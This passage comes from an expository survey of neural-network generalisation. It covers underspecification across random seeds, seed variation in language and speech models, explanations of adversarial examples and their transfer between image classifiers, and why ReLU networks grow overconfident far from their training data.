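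These results weaken the premise that nothing else in training affects which function the network learns, at least for average accuracy on ordinary test images. Different seeds can still lead to different functions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs had almost equal accuracy but disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Traces of the starting weights can also survive training in language models. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found such traces by running a trained model on random tokens.

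### Underspecification in practice

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. This condition is stronger than fitting the training examples equally well, because the models must also be about equally accurate on new inputs from the same source.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the case counts determine only that rate. If it is 0.1 per day, β could be 0.2 with *D* at 10, or 1.1 with *D* at 1. Both pairs fit the early data, but the model predicts that about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 0.4% with the second. D'Amour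 and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the starting value of *D* used in the fitting.

They could not write down the alternative solutions for deep networks, so they sampled them by training the same design repeatedly, changing only the seed or a similarly arbitrary choice. They checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran the networks on stress tests, which are inputs chosen to differ from the training data in some relevant way. If the networks failed to different degrees, the data and the training method had not determined how they would behave on those inputs, whereas a failure common to all of them might have come from a misleading pattern in the data.

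In the vision experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 separate times. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

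| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 runs varied 24 times as much as on ordinary ones. The best networks on ordinary images weren't reliably the best on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have used held-out accuracy to pick a robust network. The effect also depends on the corruption, since changing the brightness lowered accuracy by about 15 points but made little difference to the spread.

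D'Amour and colleagues also counted how often two networks gave different top answers. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. The networks also make many more mistakes on ObjectNet, and mistakes leave more room to disagree. Disagreement divided by the error rate is 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and 0.46 and 0.53 for BiT. Most of the extra disagreement therefore accompanies the extra errors, so it is not strong evidence that the outputs are more open on ObjectNet.

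A better sign of underspecification is that networks trained from some seeds were consistently more accurate on ObjectNet than networks trained from others. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy with the spread they would expect if errors fell at random among the networks. For ResNet-50, the probability that a spread as large as the one on ObjectNet would arise by chance was about 0.002. For the spread on ordinary ImageNet images, the probability was 0.2, so the networks could well have been equally good on those images.

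The medical evidence is thinner. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina from four types of camera, then tested them on photographs from a fifth. The networks' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set (one-sided *p* = 0.007), though the new camera's test set had only 287 images. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched the real frequency of disease) on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the fifth.

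A second set of ten networks classified skin conditions. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but most of this could be chance. Only one of the four types tested, with 798 images, showed variation that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) reports that including such variation between seeds in simulated comparisons of medical-imaging models raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better.

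D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. On one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 resulting models were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. The stress test used sentences about people in professions such as doctor, where a model might guess from the pronoun's gender instead of the grammar. For each model, D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely its preferences followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on this task, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a task of judging how similar two sentences are. It had little relation to accuracy on either task, so the models didn't need the stereotype to do well. Models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT tended to resemble each other, so the seed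 of the original training still mattered after fine-tuning.

### Solutions that changing the seed doesn't reveal

Changing the seed finds only the solutions that ordinary training tends to reach, so D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as conservative. Teney and colleagues tried to find out how many other solutions the data allow.

They define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes. The numerator is the volume of the largest group of networks of a given design in which every network has low error on training and validation data, and any two give different answers on nearly all off-distribution inputs. The denominator is the volume of all networks of that design. This definition conveys the idea but doesn't work literally for the two-class tasks they study. With only two possible answers, two networks that both disagree with a third on nearly all inputs must agree with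 each other on nearly all inputs.

Teney and colleagues counted how many networks they could train that fit the data in different ways. They trained several networks at once and added a penalty whenever two of them were sensitive to the same changes in the pixels. With this penalty alone, the networks often avoided it by reacting to a few isolated pixels. Such networks may differ only off the data manifold, so a second penalty kept each network sensitive mainly to changes along the manifold. Teney and colleagues say that defining underspecification without the manifold would be pointless, because practically every model would count as severely underspecified.

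They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a piece of clothing and a photographed house number. In the training data, any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still predicted the label.

Ordinary training always found the same solution. The best of eight networks scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit was the informative picture, but about 50%, which is chance, when another picture was. With the two penalties and some fine-tuning, the best of eight networks scored 99.7% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers, 81.4% on clothing and 67.4% on vehicles. These scores are close to those of networks trained directly for each test.

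The collages support the premise that many functions fit the training data, but count against the premise that nothing else determines which one a network learns. At least four solutions fit the data, but the inductive bias of ordinary training led to the easiest one every time. Someone who changed only the seed would have found that all eight networks agreed, and might have concluded that the data allowed only one solution.

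Real medical images gave a similar result. In the Camelyon17 dataset, a classifier has to recognise tumours in tissue images, and the training and test images come from different hospitals. Earlier researchers had trained full networks on it from ten seeds and found that accuracy at new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues froze one of those networks and retrained only a linear classifier on its features. Ordinary training gave 68.4% accuracy at the test hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across six seeds. When they trained 12 classifiers with both constraints, the best reached 81.6% on average. Identifying the best one required labelled images from the test hospitals, because accuracy at the training hospitals didn't show which it was.

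### Seed variation in speech and language models

The BERT models date from 2020, and later studies cover language models trained on much more text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally similar across runs of the same size, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss had jumped during training.

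The answers to individual questions were much less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If each question had four options and the models chose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

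In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models from the same family trained with different random seeds, using held-out text from their training source. Untrained models agree closely because they all give every token almost the same probability. The models became more alike as they learned how common each token is, then less alike as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed most on common tokens and grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, they ended further apart than before training.

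This fits the idea that outputs are more open where data are scarce, but it also shows that the boundary is gradual, because rare words do occur in the training text and the seed still affects how a model predicts them. The seed also matters when the dataset is small. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models from five seeds and found that accuracy on COPA, a test of cause and effect, had a standard deviation of 3.6 points (a variance of 12.83).

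More training seems to reduce the differences. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the seed. A classifier could tell which model wrote a text 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Word frequencies accounted for most of this, since a classifier that only counted pieces of words reached 44.5%. When they extended training to a trillion tokens, varying either the data order or the starting weights, the models became harder to tell apart.

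Two 2026 studies also found fairly stable scores across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* trained a three-billion-parameter model from three seeds. The three runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of standard tasks, although their scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* tested whether models from three seeds prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a learning scale from 0 to 1, though the gap was above 0.160 in a tenth of the conditions. Both studies compare total scores, so they could miss differences like those in *PolyPythias*, where models with similar accuracy got different questions right.

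Speech recognition provides the clearest recent contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter speech model with six random seeds on 460 hours of clear recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. They measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words transcribed wrongly. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. The seed with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. An eight-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern across three seeds, with differences of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

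Part of this could be because Common Voice is harder. To check, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation across seeds by the average error rate on each set. The result was 1.1% on the clear LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on a more difficult LibriSpeech set and 18.6% on Common Voice. They attribute some of the increase to difficulty and most of it to the change in the type of recording.

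All six runs started from identical weights, so the starting point can't explain these differences. The seed could affect the runs only through the order of the data and through dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In the linear argument, the openness comes from the starting weights, because every order of the data leads to the same fit. In a deep network, the order can also affect which solution training reaches.

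Adding more data of the same kind didn't reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech, the variation grew by a factor of 1.37. They then added more varied recordings to reach 960 hours, and compared how much the seed and the level of audio compression affected how unequally the model served different groups of speakers. The seed mattered more than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours, but in only 6 with 960 hours. Variety may have mattered more than quantity, but an experiment designed to separate the two was too small to settle the question.

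## What adversarial examples show about unconstrained outputs

The recordings and hospital images on which seeds gave different results came from sources unlike the training data. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network gets it wrong, and it usually still looks ordinary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and made such an example from every image they tried.

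One explanation for adversarial examples is that the alteration moves an image off the data manifold, where training did little to constrain the outputs. Several experiments support this. However, networks often misclassify adversarial examples made for other networks, which would be unlikely if outputs off the manifold were arbitrary.

### Finding a small change that causes an error

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels, either to raise the loss for the correct label or to lower it for a chosen wrong one. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change *r* that makes the network give the image *x* + *r* a chosen wrong label. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they minimised

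c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

and adjusted *c*, which sets how much the size of the change counts, until they had a small change that worked. Many later experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the pixels a short step in the direction that changes the loss fastest, shrinks the total change if it exceeds a set limit, and repeats.

A linear classifier can illustrate why small changes to an image are enough to change the answer. Suppose it multiplies each of 784 pixels, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "4" and a negative one means "9". If an image scores 3, an attacker can lower each pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and raise the others by the same amount, assuming all the pixels stay between 0 and 1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 3.92, so the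 answer becomes "9".

If the attacker instead chose at random whether to raise or lower each pixel, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by 0.005 × √784, or 0.14. The attack is 28 times as effective as random changes of the same size, a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. According to Kindermans and Staats, Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation of adversarial examples, which was that networks are too linear and their outputs are therefore easy to manipulate in this way.

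Szegedy and colleagues found a similar gap in real networks. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the attack, caused errors on 5% of images. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

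"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested that adversarial examples might form extremely rare pockets that lie near almost every image, much as rational numbers lie near every number. A single smooth boundary would explain more simply how an image can have an error close by that random noise hardly ever finds. A change of 0.058 per pixel has a Euclidean length of 0.058 × 28, or about 1.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 2.8, but it typically moves the image only 0.1 in any one direction, so it would almost never cross a flat boundary 1.6 away.

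### Directions that training never tests

From any one digit image, hundreds of directions lead away from the manifold. According to the off-manifold account, the training images provide no examples in those directions, so the output can change steeply there without raising the loss, and an attacker needs only one direction in which the output changes steeply.

In a linear model, this can happen because training leaves the part of the weights orthogonal to the data at its random starting value. Suppose the data span only 13 of 784 dimensions and the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.0316. The orthogonal part then has a length of about 0.0316 × √771, or 0.88. A step of length 0.57 along it moves the output from a correct 1 to the midpoint of 0.5, and changes each pixel by only 0.02 on average.

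Neglected starting weights are not the whole explanation. Weight decay would shrink them, and Szegedy and colleagues used it in all their MNIST experiments. For a linear classifier, increasing the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1 raised the average change needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel and the test error from 7.4% to 20%, but the attack still succeeded on every training image.

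### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training makes the network's outputs change steeply off the manifold because this helps it fit the data. They picture the manifold as a horizontal sheet with clusters of cat and non-cat images scattered across it. A decision boundary that cut vertically through the sheet would have to weave between the clusters. It is easier to lay the boundary almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that take it below the cats and above the other images.

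If the output changes steeply in the vertical direction, very shallow dimples can separate the classes, but a short vertical step from any cat image then crosses the boundary. The altered image isn't close to any real image of another class, which would explain why the alteration looks like noise rather than parts of another object.

Shamir and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They generated each input of 3,072 numbers from 128 underlying numbers, so they knew the manifold exactly. They divided the length of an attack step by the length of its part along the manifold. A random direction would give a ratio of about 4.9. On a flat manifold, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely within the manifold. On two kinds of curved manifold, it was 32.8 and 18.1.

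The flat case is evidence against simple neglect as the explanation, since the attack made almost no use of the 2,944 untrained directions available. On a curved surface, a direction that leads off the manifold at one image may lie along it at another, so the training data affect the weights in that direction. The network therefore seems to learn the steepness off a curved surface.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues had to approximate the manifold, so they used an autoencoder to estimate the directions in which each image could naturally vary: 16 for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They then ran three kinds of attack, which could move an image only in those directions, only at right angles to them, or in any direction. The table gives the average Euclidean distance each attack moved an image to cause an error. It also compares the on-manifold distance with the unrestricted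 one, and gives the ratio between them that we would expect if the steepest direction were random.

| Dataset | On-manifold distance | Off-manifold distance | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 1.05 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.87 | 0.305 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.849 | 0.152 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

When attacks could not move along the manifold, the distances were within 3% of the unrestricted ones. Attacks that had to stay on the manifold needed changes 3.5 to 6 times as long as those that stayed off it. Some of the on-manifold changes may not have caused real errors. In one, the attack closed a loop at the top of a 7, and the result looks like a 9 to a person.

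However, the last two columns give little support to the idea that training makes off-manifold directions especially steep. The ratio is only slightly above the chance level for CIFAR-10, slightly below it for ImageNet, and about half of it for MNIST. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST behaves more like their flat case because a linear classifier can handle it. In these networks, off-manifold directions seem to matter mainly because there are so many of them.

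The approximation is also rough. The autoencoder's reconstructions of digits were on average 2.1 away from the originals, twice the length of the off-manifold attack, so it could indicate the manifold's direction but not its exact position. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the autoencoders were trained on only two classes.

### Squiggles, where the manifold is known

Kindermans and Staats avoided this problem with Squiggles, their dataset of computer-drawn curves that may or may not cross themselves. The program draws each curve from a list of 1,200 numbers, and changing those numbers always produces another valid image with a known label. This let them compare attacks that altered the pixels freely with attacks that altered only the curve.

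The classifier was trained on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels. A pixel attack of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Of the nine sizes of attack tried on the curve, the most damaging reduced accuracy to 94.8%. Larger attacks on the curve did less damage, apparently because changing a curve a lot can make it easier to classify.

Pixel attacks worked on easy and difficult curves alike, while attacks on the curve itself succeeded more often on curves where a small change would alter the correct label. People also found those curves ambiguous.

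To test whether a lack of training examples caused the errors, Kindermans and Staats retrained the network on images with random noise added (standard deviation 0.08 per pixel). Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves. This is stronger evidence than measuring distances, because they changed the supposed cause and most of the errors disappeared.

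It also shows that training can affect outputs on inputs it doesn't include. Noise of this kind has a length of about 4.8 (0.08 × 60), with little variation. Almost all the noisy training images were so about 32 times as far from a clean image as the adversarial ones, yet training on them corrected most of the errors closer to the clean images.

Noise training worked less well with more pixels. At 120 by 120 pixels, the strongest attack on the curve left accuracy at 98.62%. A pixel attack of length 0.30, which keeps the change per pixel the same, reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that noise training had helped much less in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They don't expect it to scale indefinitely, because the space around the manifold grows quickly.

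### Errors on the manifold itself

Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. But by moving points along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

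They proved that errors this close are hard to avoid. If a classifier has accuracy *p* on the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve value stays below with probability *p*. For an accuracy of 99%, it is 2.33, so the distance in 500 dimensions is at most about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if the errors form a single cap covering 1% of the surface, the cap reaches nearly to the equator and is close to most other points.

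A simpler network in the same study can show how training leaves such errors. Its boundary depends on 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if all of them are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million others, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range. At a typical point, the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low, but an attack can find a point where they don't. With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the range.

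The spheres therefore show that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold, but spheres are a poor model of images. A sphere in 500 dimensions has a 499-dimensional surface, so only one direction leads off it at each point. MNIST digits have a far lower intrinsic dimension, and Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors on spheres in fewer than 100 dimensions.

The theorem also doesn't explain how close the errors are on real digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that would affect 1% of MNIST images but lie 6.59 away from an image on average. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, much closer than its error rate required.

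Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, looked for on-manifold errors in real images. They used a network that generates images from a short list of numbers, and altered those numbers until the classifier made a mistake. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy from 91.80% to 3.41%, while an ordinary pixel attack reduced it to 5.39%. But the generated images were not close to the originals, and their labels were correct only if the generator produced the intended class.

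Xiao and colleagues also tried small pixel changes restricted to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most. These reduced accuracy to 12%, while changes in the 500 directions of least variation reduced it to 22%. This is evidence that outputs are not especially steep in directions where the data hardly vary. It is weaker evidence that the errors occur on the manifold. A curved surface can extend in many directions overall but in only a few at any one point, so many of the 500 directions probably lead off the manifold at a given photograph.

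### Why examples transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others. This tendency, called transfer, is the main difficulty for the off-manifold account. If outputs off the manifold were arbitrary, a change that fools one network should affect a separately trained network no more than a random change of the same size would.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with different layer sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layer sizes as A. They then altered test images to fool A and ran all three networks on them. The table gives the share of images each network got wrong.

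| Change to the test images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A, about 0.06 per pixel | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 per pixel | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly, perhaps partly because they move an image only just past A's boundary. When enlarged, they fooled C on 43% of images, about 16 times as often as random noise did. A and C shared no training images, so memorising the same examples can't explain the transfer.

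Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main mystery their model leaves open, and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it. The shape alone would not be enough, because it determines which directions lead off the manifold but not which of those directions a network associates with cats. Two networks could both have boundaries that follow the manifold closely and still be fooled by completely different changes.

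### Predictive features that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute transfer to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. If the two classes have labels *y* of 1 and −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker alters every image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. A faint texture slightly more common in photographs of cats could be one.

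Training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, so an attack that changes those features can fool both. On this view, the altered image contains real evidence for the wrong class, although people don't notice it.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a trained network would give it a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the image with that wrong label. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

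With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. A second version replaced each class with a fixed other class, so a network that relied on the visible objects would get the test images wrong, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The small changes must therefore have carried information that also applies to real photographs.

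Shamir and colleagues offer another explanation. In their model, the first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the birds. An attack pushes birds up past the boundary and labels them "cat", and pushes cats down past it and gives them another label. To fit the new labels, the second network's boundary must run below the raised birds and above the lowered cats. This puts it almost where the first boundary was, so the second network also classifies the original cats as cats.

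They say that their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one based on features. But their explanation predicts that the second network should be about as accurate as the first, whereas Ilyas and colleagues measured a fall from 95.3% to 43.7%. It should also work for any direction the first network uses as "up", even one that no other network shares.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the relabelling experiment twice, first with ordinary adversarial changes and then with changes designed to fool the first network without affecting others trained from different seeds. Preetum Nakkiran had used the same method in an earlier experiment. With ordinary changes, the new networks scored 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones. With changes that didn't transfer, they scored 11.3% and 7.8%, which is about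 chance.

A new network learns about real photographs from the relabelled images only if the changes to those images also affect other networks. This suggests that the transferable changes involve features shared between networks rather than an arbitrary direction that raises the output. But the changes that didn't transfer were also more fragile, which may have made them harder for a new network to learn from. Random cropping, flipping and similar alterations restored the correct answer for 85.7% of the images with these changes, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial images.

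Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. This would make sense if architectures differ in which non-robust features they tend to learn, so transfer may depend on inductive bias as well as on the data.

### Errors specific to one network

Some adversarial examples don't rely on features that networks share. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and measured how common they are. They attacked one ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and gave the altered images to four copies trained from other seeds. For each image, they measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the copies' average probabilities before and after the change, then divided it by the typical distance between real images of the two classes involved. A score near 0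 means the change hardly affected the copies, and a score of 1 means it affected them as much as switching to a real image of the other class.

When the attack could change each colour value by at most 3 levels out of 255, 39.6% of the successful examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% with a limit of 5 levels and 0.2% with a limit of 8. The smallest successful changes often exploit weaknesses of one particular network, while larger ones almost always exploit something its copies share.

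The two kinds of error also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 3 levels from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average change needed to affect the shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, raised that average to 1.61.

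Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and shared features probably lie on a continuum. The copies also all used the same architecture, ResNet-50, so a high score could reflect a bias of that architecture as well as a pattern in the photographs.

### Superposition

A related proposal concerns how networks store features. A hidden layer often represents a feature as a direction, and a layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the layer stores more than *n* features by letting their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This causes little trouble if few features are active at once, because the network can learn to filter out small activations.

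Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversarial attacks exploit overlaps between a network's features. For example, if 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1, to the target. Ordinary images would rarely activate so many overlapping features in this combination, so training would do little to prevent the effect.

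They tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition for the same data.

The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could only test whether adversarial training changes it. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a layer's activity into separate features, and found that the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but they did not measure superposition directly.

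Superposition is compatible with the off-manifold account, because it can let errors build up on combinations of features that are rare in the data. It would also be compatible with transfer if separately trained networks had similar overlaps. The small networks developed similar arrangements with and without adversarial training, but image classifiers trained on different data might not.

### What survives of the off-manifold account

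The claim that missing training examples leave room for errors still holds, and adversarial training further supports it. On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues' network trained against pixel attacks kept 95.5% accuracy under them, but only 15.5% under attacks that used generated images. A network trained against generated images had 96.8% accuracy under those attacks and 2.1% under pixel attacks. Training on both kinds gave about 96% accuracy under each. On CIFAR-10, however, training on both gave only 49.8% and 28.5%, so supplying the missing examples doesn't always solve the problem.

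The manifold itself is less important than the account suggests. The errors on the spheres were on the manifold, but in a region so small that none of 20 million random points fell in it. Training seems to leave errors wherever there is little or no data to test the outputs. For images, most such places are off the manifold, because most directions from an image lead off it.

Networks trained on separate images make many of the same errors in these places, so their outputs there are not generally arbitrary. The data and the networks' shared inductive bias must influence them. These outputs are partly stable across seeds but still wrong. The errors that look most arbitrary are specific to a single network, and they are common only among the smallest successful attacks.

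## How networks behave far from their data

An adversarial example lies very close to a real image. Much further from the data, a network's outputs could change from one input to the next without any pattern, or they could follow a regular pattern that does not depend on the training data.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates the second possibility with the function sin(x) on inputs from −π to π. The polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880 stays within 0.007 of the sine over that range. If the training data contain more noise than that, and there aren't too many examples, no test inside the range can reliably show which curve produced them. Neither curve is erratic, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

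Most of the theory and experiments describe one of two regular patterns far from the training data, in which a network's outputs either grow along a straight line or settle near a constant. However, *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) found that networks tend to behave unpredictably on inputs that the training distribution never produces. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the networks much more predictable.

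### Why confidence rises along a ray

A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its total through unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is an affine function of the input (a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant). The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern form a region with flat sides that is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. There are finitely many patterns, so there are finitely many regions.

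Now take an input *x* and multiply all its numbers by α. As α grows, the input moves away from the origin along a ray. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back, so after finitely many crossings it must enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit for class *k* is

fₖ(αx) = sₖα + cₖ

where the slope sₖ and the offset cₖ no longer change. The gap between the logits of two classes is therefore a straight line too, and unless their slopes are equal, it grows without limit. The softmax function then gives the class with the steepest slope a probability that tends to 1.

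Suppose *x* has length 1, so that α is the distance from the origin, and two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 with no offsets. At a distance of 10 the gap is 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. At a distance of 50 the gap is 10, and the confidence is 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that moving far enough from the data in almost any direction makes a ReLU network highly confident. Their theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical weights, which they think is almost always true of a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence. The problem comes from the ReLU architecture, and some other classifiers don't have it. A radial basis function network scores an input by its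 closeness to the training examples, so when the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the classes become equally likely.

The theorem doesn't specify which class wins, and the training data may not determine it either. In the two-pixel network, the logits along the ray through (0.9, 0.1) are 1.6α for "left" and 0 for "right". The extra neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) is off for all real pixels but switches on at α = 3 on this ray. Beyond that point, the altered network's logit for "right" is 3(α − 3), which overtakes 1.6α at about α = 6.4. At α = 20, the original network assigns almost all probability to "left" and the altered one to "right".

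Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most of the enlarged images were no longer valid because some of their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images for this reason. But when they cut the pixels back to the valid range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

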